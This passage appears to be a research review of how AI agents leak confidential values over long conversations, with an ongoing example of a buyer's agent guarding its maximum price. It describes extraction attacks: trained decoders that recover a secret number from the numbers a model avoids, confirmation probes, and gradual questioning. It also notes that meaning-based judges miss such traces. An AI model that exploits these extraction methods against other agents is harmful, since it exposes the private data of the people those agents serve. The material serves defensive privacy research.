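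The stricter instruction made most models overcorrect. Told to avoid anything related to "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. The reader then tended to pick the wrong story, and a score far below 50% is as informative as one far above it. For GPT-5.4, someone who knew about this habit could reverse every choice and be right 91% of the time. That reveals more than half a bit about which of the two words was the secret, while stories written under the milder instruction revealed almost nothing.

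In practice, a reader would have to know about the habit in advance. When told to look for things the writer seemed to avoid, the reader scored above 50% only for Opus and Grok. The stricter instruction also reduced correct guesses of the exact word from 45 to 2 in 210 attempts.

The milder instruction helped most of the five models that were also tested with no instruction. It lowered the reader's score by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, but made no difference for Opus. Larger models leaked more. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models showed no detectable leakage, but the reader was right 84% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter version. In the Gemma family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to at least 83% at 12 and 27 billion.

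A secret can show in fewer ways in a negotiation message than in a story. Short jokes leaked nothing about the secret word, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was. Guesses based on five-paragraph essays were also close to chance for every model except Llama. A number such as 140 also has no obvious theme or imagery.

### Numbers that a model avoids

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* shows another way numbers can leak. The researchers gave eight models a secret number and told them never to reveal or hint at it. They then sent the models harmless requests, such as "Generate 20 random 2-digit numbers", and trained a second model, the decoder, to guess the secret from the replies. All eight models refused every direct request for the number.

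The decoder recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered the whole number 82% of the time for Opus and 44% for Gemini. It did no better than chance on secrets of four or more digits for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast.

The likely reason is that a model told to protect 42 avoids writing 42, even in a list of random numbers. Opus wrote its secret number 63% less often than it would have by chance, so the number's rarity stands out over enough lists. When the prompt contained several other numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover only the protected one, so the signal seems to come from the instruction to protect the number, not just from its presence in the prompt.

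This may be why Opus leaked more under a long, strict policy than under a one-line instruction. GPT-5.4 also leaked more under the policy, where the decoder got 62% of its digits right, compared with 17% under the one-line instruction and 10% by chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure stayed between 66% and 71% whatever the wording.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a light model, also leaked heavily, so small size did not reliably prevent leakage. More training seemed to increase it. A two-digit secret started with 6.6 bits of uncertainty. In the open model OLMo 3, the uncertainty that remained fell from 2.9 bits before the later stages of training to 1.4 bits after them.

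The requests were ordinary, but the decoder used to read the answers needed thousands of example replies from the same model, which cost up to $134 for Opus with two-digit secrets. A cooperative supplier would have no reason to collect them. The most revealing requests asked for long lists of numbers, while open-ended writing revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets.

One-digit secrets did leave traces in more natural text. A decoder recovered the digit from Opus's replies to 178 requests from real users 61% of the time, even after the researchers had deleted every digit from the text. A judge that reads for meaning, like the one in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, would probably miss such traces.

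Neither study measured how leakage accumulates over the turns of a conversation. Each story was a single message. The decoder could combine up to ten replies, but each came from a fresh conversation, and the few prompts with two turns leaked almost nothing. The closest test was an attack on the four-digit secrets in which each request asked for numbers beginning with the digits recovered so far. This raised the success rate for Opus from 44% to 82% but did not help with Gemini. An experiment could measure accumulation in a negotiation by giving a reader the first 5, 25 and then 50 messages and recording how many of the 64 possible prices the reader could rule out each time.

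## Whether leaks grow with conversation length

A few studies have counted leaks in conversations of different lengths, up to about twenty turns. The total usually rises with length, but it would do so even if the privacy instruction weren't weakening, because each turn is another chance to leak. If the instruction were weakening, the leak rate per turn would have to rise. Instead, it mostly peaks in the first few turns and then stays low and fairly steady. These results are more encouraging for long conversations than the mechanisms would lead us to expect, but the tests were short and often used scripted questions or weak models.

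### One turn or six

Sharma and colleagues set out to measure how conversation length affects leaks in cooperative dialogue. Their 10 invented users come from *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark in which a model writes single messages. Pairing each user with the nine others in 49 tasks gave 4,410 instances. In each, a user's agent (the sender) contacts another agent that plays a role such as landlord or psychiatrist. The conversations last one or six turns. The paper also calls turns "rounds", so each turn probably includes a message from both agents.

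The agents ran under three system prompts. One was empty. The privacy prompt told them to consider who was sending a fact, who would receive it and for what task. The task prompt stressed that the task had to succeed and that the agent had to share every necessary fact, though it also included the words "without sharing any unnecessary or private information".

The leak rate is the share of unsuitable facts that the sender states in full anywhere in the conversation. Three senders have results at both lengths:

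| Leak rate, one turn → six turns | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 1.58% → 4.95% | 2.39% → 2.36% | 0.55% → 0.77% |
| Privacy prompt | 1.89% → 2.80% | 2.05% → 1.98% | 0.54% → 0.80% |
| Task prompt | 2.11% → 4.53% | 2.74% → 2.55% | 0.65% → 0.89% |

The paper's table gives these figures ten times as large and labels them as percentages, so the top left entry reads 15.8 and 49.5. That must be a mistake, because the text gives the same two rates as roughly 0.016 and 0.049. The smaller figures are also more plausible. A CIMemories user has, on average, about 84 facts that don't belong in a given task, so a leak rate of 49.5% would mean about 41 leaked facts in six turns, compared with about four at 4.95%.

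According to the abstract, leakage "compounds with conversation length, rising up to 3×". The threefold rise occurred in one model with one prompt. Llama's rate rose 1.4-fold with the empty prompt, from about half a fact per conversation to two thirds. Qwen3-8B's rate didn't rise at all, although the text groups it with Qwen3-4B-Thinking as a reasoning model that leaks more in longer conversations.

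Leaks slowed down over the six-turn conversations, although the word "compounds" also suggests that they speed up. The share of private facts leaked in each turn peaked at the first or second turn for almost every sender, and then fell. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it was about 4.6% at turn 2 and 1.3% at turn 6. The model's total for the whole conversation with the empty prompt was 4.95%. If these figures come from the same condition, the facts stated in turn 2 make up over 90% of everything the model leaked, and the later turns mostly repeated facts it had already leaked.

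An early peak makes sense, since the sender writes first and has to explain why it is getting in touch. In one published example, an agent applying for an adoption loan gives the loan officer five necessary facts and also mentions the applicant's sobriety. The buyer's agent could make the same mistake by opening with a full account of what the buyer wants and can afford.

Much of what leaks seems to depend on chance. Sharma and colleagues compared the first turns of one-turn and six-turn conversations with the same settings, and found only about 10% of the leaked facts were the same. So each further turn could leak a different fact, even if the agent is no more likely to leak on later turns than on earlier ones.

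The privacy prompt limited the growth in leaks in the one model where they grew much. At six turns, it cut leakage by 43% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, by 16% in Qwen3-8B and not at all in Llama. The paper reports an average reduction of about 61%, based on leak rates of 17.8% and 7%. Those rates are several times the paper's other figures for full leaks, so they may include partial leaks.

### Sharing more of everything

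Longer conversations could also contain more leaks because the agent shares more of everything, including what the task needs. Sharma and colleagues measured this second quantity as completeness, the share of necessary facts that the sender passes on. Averaged over the three prompts at six turns, the senders compare as follows:

| Sender | Completeness | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 40.5% | 4.0% |
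| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 33.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 27.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7% | 0.9% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.92. Sharma and colleagues conclude that, in current systems, an agent's ability to do the task is structurally linked to its tendency to leak.

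That conclusion is too strong. Seven models from two families are a small sample, and among them Llama-3.1-70B shared slightly more of the necessary facts than Qwen3-8B-Thinking while leaking a third less. The privacy prompt reduced leakage without reducing average completeness, which went from 33.2% to 33.5%. Stronger models can also leak less while sharing as many necessary facts. In the single-message tasks of Mireshghallah and colleagues, GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B both passed on about 57% of the necessary facts, but GPT-5 leaked 25% of the private ones at least once and Qwen-3 32B leaked 69%.

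The models often get the level of detail wrong. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed and 14% of those it didn't. Mireshghallah and colleagues say that models pick the right subject but fail to separate the details they should share from those they shouldn't. The buyer's agent could make the same mistake when the supplier asks about money, because its payment terms and maximum price are both financial details, but only the terms are suitable to share.

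### When the first leak comes

Park and colleagues tested agents that each had an explicit privacy constraint, in conversations of up to 20 turns. In 720 conversations with a privacy score of zero, about 75% of first violations came within the first three turns. The researchers interpret the opening as a vulnerable phase, before an agent has settled on what to disclose.

The full distribution supports another interpretation. For each turn, the table shows how many conversations had not leaked before it and what share of those leaked at that turn.

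| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet leaked | 720 | 507 | 269 | 181 | 104 | 71 | 38 | 28 | 19 |
| Leaked at this turn | 30% | 47% | 33% | 43% | 32% | 46% | 26% | 32% | 32% |

The share rises and falls with no clear trend. These figures would fit if some conversations leak at a rate of roughly 40% per turn throughout and others never leak. Most first leaks would then come early even if the agent got no better at keeping the secret.

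The figures can't prove this reading, because they leave out every conversation without a serious leak. Every conversation still counted at turn 9 therefore leaks eventually, which raises the later percentages and could hide a real decline. Either way, only 13 of the 720 conversations had their first leak at turn 10 or later.

The analysis in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* does include the conversations that stayed clean. It follows one protected value in each of 970 scripted runs, and records whether any agent has disclosed it by turn 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20. From the published counts, one can work out the average chance of a first disclosure at each turn among the runs that were still clean:

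| Turns | Clean at the start | First disclosures | Average chance per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 19 | 2.0% |
| 2–3 | 951 | 211 | 11.8% |
| 4–5 | 740 | 13 | 0.9% |
| 6–10 | 727 | 30 | 0.8% |
| 11–20 | 697 | 66 | 1.0% |

Of the 339 first disclosures, 62% came in turns 2 and 3. The paper describes disclosure as front-loaded and finds no evidence of sustained accumulation. The rate did not keep climbing, but it did not fall to zero, and about a third of first disclosures came after turn 3. If a rate of 1% per turn continued from turn 20 to turn 50, 26% of the conversations that had not leaked by turn 20 would leak by turn 50. In a long negotiation, these later leaks could matter as much as the early peak.

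The only hint of a late rise comes from the count that excludes tool calls and shared memory. There, the average chance of disclosure per turn doubles from 0.5% in turns 6 to 10 to 1.0% in turns 11 to 20, while in the full count it barely changes. The 0.5% figure is based on only 19 disclosures, and the 970 runs are pairs that differ only in the protected value, so they provide less information than 970 independent runs would.

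### Many tasks with the same secrets

Mireshghallah and colleagues' results show how much leaks can accumulate without any erosion. They measured the share of a user's facts that the model had revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. For GPT-5, this share was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the model did each of the 40 tasks five times, the share reached 25.1%.

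Each task here is a new conversation with the same stored facts, so no instruction gets older and the model has no earlier replies to copy. The growth must therefore come from more opportunities to leak, as in the constant-rate pattern. A constant leak chance of about 0.25% per task would produce 9.6% after 40 tasks.

Doing every task five times should then have produced $1 - 0.904^5$, or about 40%. The observed figure is much lower, probably because some facts leak repeatedly and others hardly ever do, so repeating the tasks soon exposes few new facts.

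Leakage also increased with the number of unsuitable facts in memory, while completeness stayed the same. That could matter in a long negotiation, because the buyer's agent may learn more confidential information as it goes. If it already knows the buyer's maximum price and learns at turn 12 that the buyer's stock runs out in March, it has two secrets to keep from then on. More leaks after turn 12 would not show that it had become worse at protecting the maximum price.

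### What the counterpart asks

The content of a turn seems to matter far more than its position in the conversation. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, every turn after the opening belongs to one of seven scripted types, such as handing over a task or making small talk. In one type, the confirmation probe, an agent asks another to confirm, deny or restate a specific value. These turns had the 25.9% disclosure rate mentioned earlier.

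Probes made up only 8% of all turns but 58% of the turns with a disclosure. The average disclosure rate across all other types of turn was 1.7%, so an agent would have to go through about 18 of them to run the same risk as in a single probe. One question from the supplier, such as "So your limit is 140, right?", could therefore carry as much risk as a large part of an ordinary negotiation.

This also casts doubt on the early peak. About 85% of first disclosures happened in confirmation probes, so their timing largely follows that of the probes. If the script tended to place the first probe at turn 2 or 3, that alone could have produced the peak.

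Attackers' questions show a similar pattern. In *POLAR-Bench*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models a document, a task and a privacy policy, and had them talk to another model that tried to extract protected facts. They compared five styles of attack. The most damaging on average was a set of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions that did not build on the model's replies. A gradual attack over three to six turns also did considerable harm, while models resisted a single direct request more easily. The gradual attack and the direct request differ in what they ask as well as in length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. But if length mattered most, the gradual attack should have done the most damage.

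*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) also found that content matters, in a much longer test of personas rather than secrets. Seven models played assigned characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They kept to their characters less well as the dialogues went on, but the results depended strongly on whether a dialogue was about the character or about completing a task. Kruthof's experiment with research proposals also suggests that content matters, since models kept to their constraints better when the user only wrote "Continue."

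Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the models drifted back towards how they behave when given no character to play. If a confidentiality instruction faded in the same way, the buyer's agent would return to its default of answering questions helpfully. The fading would do no visible harm until the supplier asked about money, so a test in which the agents discussed only delivery dates could miss it.

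### Differences between models

Leak rates differ more between models than between short and long conversations. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, going from one turn to six at most tripled the leak rate. But at six turns with the empty prompt, Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked more than six times as much as Llama-3.1-8B.

The gap was even wider in POLAR-Bench. Frontier models withheld over 99% of the protected facts, even though the other side was attacking. The weakest small model, SmolLM3-3B, gave away more than half. Size alone does not explain the gap, since Llama-3.3-70B withheld 98% while Apertus-70B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model withheld 58% and 56%. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, were a better predictor. Across 20 models, they had a correlation of 0.75 with the share of facts withheld.

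These results are further evidence that leaking does not always rise with usefulness. The overall score in POLAR-Bench is the average of the percentage of protected facts withheld and the percentage of necessary facts shared. GLM-5.1 scored 94.6, so it must have shared at least 89% of what the task needed. It had an explicit policy to follow, while the agents of Sharma and colleagues had at most a general principle. It is also a much stronger model than any of theirs.

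A model that withholds a fact from an attacker will probably withhold it from a polite supplier too, but it can be more inclined to help a cooperative partner. When Park and colleagues tested both kinds of partner, an adversarial one lowered the share of conversations that achieved the task without a privacy violation by only about one percentage point for the stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 14 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. However, even with cooperative partners, about a quarter of the conversations that GPT-5.1 started had a privacy violation. That is much worse than one would expect from the 99% in POLAR-Bench. The gap could come from differences in the tests' secrets, their scoring or how long the agents talk.

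The software around the model can also affect how much agents leak. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* ran the same scenarios with the same model, Qwen3-32B, in eight frameworks for connecting agents. Unauthorised disclosures ranged from 0.3% of recorded events in one framework to 43% in another. Some frameworks pass messages between agents and others give them a shared memory, which may explain part of the difference.

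Leak rates also depend on the kind of secret. In the same study, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed structured details such as account numbers or salaries to agents that had no right to them in at most 3.7% of cases, compared with 28% for confidential strategies and 36% for internal notes. The buyer's maximum price is a number like a salary, but it is also part of a negotiating strategy, so it's unclear whether the 3.7% or the 28% figure is the better guide to how often it would leak.

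The evidence on whether reasoning reduces leaks is contradictory. Sharma and colleagues found that Qwen3 models leaked slightly more when they reasoned before answering. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the reasoning version of a larger Qwen-3 model leaked less than the ordinary version and was about as complete. A developer has to test the particular model to find out whether reasoning helps.

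### How scoring and short tests distort the picture

Zheng and colleagues count a leak when a program finds the protected value in the transcript. This makes the score easy to reproduce, but they acknowledge that it misses paraphrases. If the buyer's agent wrote "anything under 141 works for us", a program searching for "140" would miss it. A score of 99% withheld could leave out some leaks, especially by capable models that are good at rephrasing.

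Counting only complete disclosures can also hide growth in leaks over time. The judge model that Mireshghallah and colleagues used counts a fact as leaked only if the message contains its entire value. If such a judge checked each message of a negotiation separately, it would count a blunt early disclosure but miss a series of hints that together reveal the price by turn 40. The measured leaks would then cluster early even if the supplier learned most of the secret late.

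Scoring a whole transcript has the opposite effect. The judge in the study by Sharma and colleagues combines parts of a fact from different sentences, so two partial disclosures in different turns can count as one full leak. This may explain some of the growth in leaks from one turn to six. That growth would still be a real loss of privacy, because the counterpart can combine the parts too, but it would not mean that the agent had become less careful.

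Model judges also make mistakes, and false alarms are a particular problem when studying length. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, humans labelled 299 of the cases that simple matching couldn't settle. The judge missed 2 of the 32 real leaks and wrongly flagged 3 of the 267 harmless cases, a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. At that rate, a judge that checked each message separately would report at least one leak in about 25% of 25-message conversations that contained none. Measured leakage would therefore rise with length even if no agent leaked anything.

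The same error rate makes the later turns in that study hard to interpret. After turn 3, the average chance of a first disclosure was about 1% per turn, close to the judge's false-alarm rate. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the judge scores each channel of a run separately and exact matching settles most cases without the judge. Judge errors could still account for part of the steady late rate, but the peak at turns 2 and 3 is far too large to be explained that way.

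The judge's results also depend on its threshold. With the stricter setting from an earlier benchmark, it would have missed 6 of the 32 real leaks without raising fewer false alarms. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between their judge's privacy scores and human ratings of 80 dialogues. This strong correlation mainly shows that the judge ranks conversations much as people do. It could still place the first violation at the wrong turn.

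Short tests are perhaps the greatest limitation, because they barely detect slow erosion. The invented agent with the rising leak rate leaked in 40% of conversations by turn 50, but in only 8% by turn 20 and 0.8% by turn 6. In a six-turn experiment, it would almost certainly rank among the safest agents.

Park and colleagues similarly note that their own experiment was limited to 20 turns and that agents may behave qualitatively differently in longer interactions. To detect a gradual decline in privacy, an experiment would have to run to about fifty turns and have people check the flagged messages.

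## Restating the confidentiality rule during the conversation

If the buyer's agent follows its confidentiality rule less well as a negotiation gets longer, the simplest remedy is for the agent's software to repeat the rule later in the context. Such reminders are easy to add, and in most tests so far models followed instructions better with them. But those tests involved personas, formats and user goals. No published experiment appears to have measured whether reminders reduce leaks of a secret in a cooperative conversation.

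A 50-token reminder is only 0.1% of a 50,000-token context, so if it works, the reason is probably not that the rule takes up more of the context. It may work because it comes near the end, since the models that Canaverde and colleagues tested followed a new instruction at exchange 41 about as well as they had followed the first one at the start.

A reminder may also lead the model to check its next message against the rule. This effect could matter more, because models often break rules they can still recite. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven recent models a standing rule, such as never recommending a product above 50 dollars, and then moved on to related questions. Whenever a model broke its rule, they asked it to restate the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, and it could do so in 70 of 79 cases.

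### Schedules and their cost

A developer can send reminders at fixed intervals, before every message, or only when a sensitive topic comes up. The developer can also keep each reminder in the history or delete it after one reply. In *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs, the software gives the simulated users a new instruction for each message and then deletes that instruction. *Retcon* (2026) instead rewrites the history so that an instruction precedes every past turn as well as the current one.

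Suppose the buyer's agent opens the negotiation and writes 25 of the 50 messages. Its system prompt has 500 tokens, each message has 200, and each reminder has 50. Because every request includes the full history, the agent reads about 132,500 tokens over the negotiation without reminders. The table shows what reminders add.

| Reminder before the agent's | Extra tokens if removed after one reply | Extra tokens if kept |
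|---|---|---|
| 8th, 15th and 22nd messages | 150 (0.1%) | 1,650 (1.2%) |
| every fifth message | 250 (0.2%) | 2,750 (2.1%) |
| every message | 1,250 (0.9%) | 16,250 (12.3%) |

Saving tokens is therefore a poor reason to ration short reminders, at least if the software removes them. A topic trigger could even use more tokens than it saves. A second model that checks each of the supplier's messages for questions about money would read nearly 5,000 tokens, about four times as many as reminding the agent every time would use.

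The better argument for a trigger is that it can put the reminder just before the agent answers a request to confirm or deny a value. Such requests accounted for most of the turns with a disclosure in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, so the reminder would address much of the risk. It would miss cases where the agent volunteers its limit to close a deal, because the supplier has said nothing to set off the trigger.

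Retcon has a different advantage. It puts the rule in front of every past message, so even a message that obeys a prohibition just by leaving something out becomes an example for the agent to copy. Earlier replies do seem to act as examples. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, edited the assistant's replies in conversations of up to 50 exchanges so that all of them either followed a rule or broke it. All four models tested, from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, followed the rule more often in the final reply if the earlier replies had followed it. The same result suggests a danger, because once the agent has leaked something, the rewritten history shows the rule followed by a message that breaks it, which the agent may also copy.

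### Drift as a process that settles

Occasional reminders make most sense if behaviour levels off between them. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it does. They gave a small model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next token. They define drift at turn $t$ as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

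$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here $q_t(y)$ is the small model's probability for token $y$ and $p_t(y)$ is the reference model's. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly. It measures distance from GPT-4.1's behaviour, which is only a stand-in for following the instruction. They then describe how it changes:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g(D_t)$ is the model's systematic tendency to drift or recover, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise, and $\delta_t$ is the correction from a reminder. If large divergences tend to shrink and small ones tend to grow, the divergence stays near an equilibrium $D^*$, and reminders should lower that equilibrium.

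In one of the paper's two experiments, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user made increasingly incompatible requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In the other, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters played customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations, and a reminder restated each customer's goal at turns 4 and 7.

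Reminders helped the simulated customers modestly. Averaged over all turns, divergence fell by 6% to 12%, from 5.8 to 5.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 6.8 to 6.4 for Qwen2-7B and from 6.9 to 6.1 for Llama-3.1-70B, although the paper's text also gives reductions of up to 30%. A judge model scored how well the messages fitted the customer's goal and profile, and these scores rose more clearly, from between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5 to between 3.3 and 3.4. Divergence usually dropped right after a reminder, but sometimes drift then resumed.

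To estimate the equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

The expected change is zero at the equilibrium, $D_t = -a/b$. For Llama-3.1-8B without reminders, $a$ is 29.2 and $b$ is −1.432, so the equilibrium is 20.4. With reminders, it is 17.6. The paper calls the downward shift consistent across models, but the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. These values are about three times the divergences of the simulated customers. They match the scale of the rewriting task, where the reminders came at turns 3 and 6, so they probably don't measure the effect of reminders at turns 4 and 7.

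The slopes could be negative even without the restoring force that Dongre and colleagues think pulls the model back. If each turn's divergence is an independent random draw around an average $m$, then after a draw of $D_t$ the expected change is $m - D_t$. The line therefore has a slope of −1, and the "equilibrium" is the average. The line would also explain half of the variance in the changes. For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, the slope was −1.05 and the line explained 49%. The data suggest that divergence stayed level over eight turns, but they don't show that a force kept it there.

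With reminders, the fitted line for Llama-3.1-8B has a slope of $b = −2.44$, which implies that the divergence would never settle. In this model, each deviation from the equilibrium is $1 + b$ times the last one, so the divergence would alternate between the two sides of 17.6, each time landing 1.44 times as far away. The odd slope is probably an accident of fitting only seven changes, which is all an eight-turn conversation provides.

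The theory has a problem too. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the divergence at turn $t$ and its equilibrium. The paper sets an upper limit on this distance:

$$e_t \le \lambda^t e_0 + \frac{\epsilon - \bar\delta}{1-\lambda}$$

$\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, $\epsilon$ is the largest possible noise, and $\bar\delta$ is the average correction. If corrections are stronger than the noise, the last term is negative. For example, with $\lambda = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\bar\delta = 2$, the last term is −2. Once the first term has shrunk to almost zero, the distance from the equilibrium would have to be below −2. A distance can't be negative, so the bound fails in the case where reminders work best.

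A steady correction lowers the equilibrium by $\bar\delta/(1-\lambda)$, and the divergence stays within $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$ of the new level despite the noise. But the effect of a single reminder is multiplied by $\lambda$ each turn. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an eighth of it remains after three turns. With a slope of −1, $\lambda$ is zero and nothing remains by the next turn. If that is roughly right, a reminder at turn 7 has little effect on the answer to a question at turn 20.

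In one of the paper's examples, a simulated airline customer gives the agent a date of birth despite instructions not to. But neither the divergence nor the judge's score measures such disclosures separately, so the results can't show whether reminders prevented any.

### Timing and content

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The friend, played by another model, asked short questions and never mentioned the persona. The test included 1,200 conversations of 28 messages, 14 from each side. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire with a maximum score of 54.

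The experiment varied the content and timing of reminders. The short reminder was two sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt, and the full reminder repeated the whole persona. On the fixed schedule, reminders came after the 8th, 16th and 24th messages. On the adaptive schedule, they came whenever the score had moved by about 4.3 points or more from its first value. In another condition, a monitor model read the last four messages and the ratings, then wrote two to four sentences about what to correct.

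| Reminder | First score → last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 → 7.6 | |
| Short, fixed schedule | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, adaptive | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Full, fixed schedule | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Full, adaptive | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored, adaptive | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the decline without stopping it. Adaptive timing had no reliable advantage overall, even though it usually sent at least as many reminders as the fixed schedule. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than referring back to it. Tailored reminders worked far better than either, but the comparison was biased in their favour because the monitor saw the questionnaire items that the judges later scored and could steer the student towards the test.

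Each reminder had a brief effect. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between two ratings if the model had received the full persona between them, and fell by 5.2 points if it had not. Part of that gap arose because the score fell steeply early on, before any reminder. But the software removed each reminder after one reply, and the score evidently began falling again soon afterwards. Sending five reminders instead of three raised the final score only slightly, from 13.2 to 13.6 with the full persona and from 10.9 to 12.2 with the short version.

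An adaptive schedule of this kind would work badly for a secret, because the agent may already have revealed it by the time a monitor detects the drift. Unlike a student's excessive attentiveness, which can be corrected later, a supplier's knowledge of the maximum price can't be undone. The finding that tailored reminders work seems more useful for confidentiality. When the supplier asks what unit price to quote against, the software could tell the agent, "The supplier is asking about the maximum price. Don't give or comment on any figure; ask for three quotes." This reminder would address the risk in the incoming message before the agent makes a mistake.

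### Reminding before the rule fails

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before a model reaches its safe turn depth, and writes in the abstract that this "restores compliance without retraining". None of the trials tested this, because the model read the rules only once in each, at turn 2. The claim is an inference from the theory that a rule has less effect the further back it is in the conversation.

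The recommended reminder intervals, at most seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and ten for Mistral Large 3, are also too long, because Mistral broke the bullet-point rule in nearly half of the trials at turn 10. A reminder at that point would leave any earlier bulleted lists in the history, where the model could copy them.

Zhu and Yuan tested reminders by telling a model, after it had broken its rule, that the rule still applied and asking it to comply. This fully restored compliance in 25 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47 failures, 9 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 12, and 5 of GPT-5.4's 7. Some of those recoveries might have happened without the reminder, since the models broke their rules only some of the time.

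The researchers also tried to prevent failures by placing the current rule before every message, rewording it so that a program or model could check it, and allowing up to two retries if a reply failed the check. At turn 12, Gemini satisfied both its rule and the user's request 54% of the time without help, 66% when the rule was repeated, and 78% with the full procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 88%, 92% and 96% of the time. On average, repeating the rule accounted for 62% of the full procedure's gain and added about 13% to the number of tokens. The rest of the gain came from the checkable wording and the retries.

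These percentages are rough, so the direction of the results is more believable than their size. According to the paper, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 98.4% of the time overall but no more than 96% of the time on any of the five kinds of rule, which is impossible if the overall figure is an average over equal groups.

### The nearest test on a secret

Robinette and colleagues tested a set of rules similar to confidentiality rules. The user tells the model that the password is, for example, "green" and that it must never use that word. After up to 50 exchanges, the user asks either something unrelated or a question such as what colour grass is on a sunny day. The researchers compared stating the rule only in the first message with repeating it in every user message. They report that their remedies for long conversations, which also included summarization and changes to the model's attention, improved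 compliance by up to 79%.

That figure is the best result across different remedies and rules, most of which had nothing to do with passwords, so it can't show how well a reminder protects a secret. The scoring also checks which words a model uses rather than what information it reveals. A model fails if it answers "green" to the question about grass, even though that answer doesn't reveal the password, but it would pass if it said the password is the colour of grass.

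In studies that measured real disclosures, agents received privacy instructions in the starting prompt and no reminders afterward. These studies include the dialogues of Sharma and colleagues and the group chats in which Juneja and colleagues told agents about the penalties for leaking. Either setup could easily be adapted to test reminders directly. The supplier would ask about the budget at message 45, just after the agent's software had restated the rule, inserted an unrelated reminder of the same length, or inserted nothing. The unrelated reminder is a control, since any interruption might make the agent more careful.

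### Wording

Since reminders stand right next to the message they are meant to influence, their wording may matter more than that of the original rule. A bare ban would be "Never reveal the maximum price." A fuller version might be:

> Keep the maximum price secret from the supplier, who could use it to charge more. Do not state, confirm, deny or correct any figure for it. You may discuss it with the buyer's finance department.

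No study seems to have compared wordings like these in a negotiation, but some evidence supports each addition. Kaneko and colleagues told a support agent not to state, presuppose or ask to confirm a user's attributes unless the user raised them. Leakage fell to about the level of an agent without memory of earlier sessions, and the agent was just as helpful. Anonymizing the user's messages or the stored summaries also reduced leakage, but made the conversations worse. The instruction probably worked well because it listed the acts that give information away and specified when they were allowed.

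Naming the protected item may matter because models seem to judge sensitivity by what an item looks like. In *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026), users mentioned a private detail at the start of a conversation and asked for it after up to six turns on other topics, sometimes with added pressure. Three models repeated card numbers and social security numbers in at most 6% of cases, but email addresses in 57% to 81% and phone numbers in 46% to 71%. Many of these answers were not leaks, since nobody had told the models to keep anything private and users may well be entitled to a phone number they gave earlier. The difference still suggests that models protect some kinds of information more than others. A maximum price of 140 dollars looks even less like a secret than a phone number does, so a reminder to "protect sensitive information" might not lead the agent to protect it.

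Stricter wording can increase leaks. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more of a secret number under a long policy. An attacker would need many replies to exploit this effect, but it is a reason not to make each reminder stricter than the last.

### Side effects

A reminder should not contain the secret. "Do not tell the supplier that our maximum is 140" puts the number as close to the agent's next message as the rule, so any extra influence that recent text has applies to both. The agent already has the figure in its system prompt, so the reminder only needs to mention "the maximum price".

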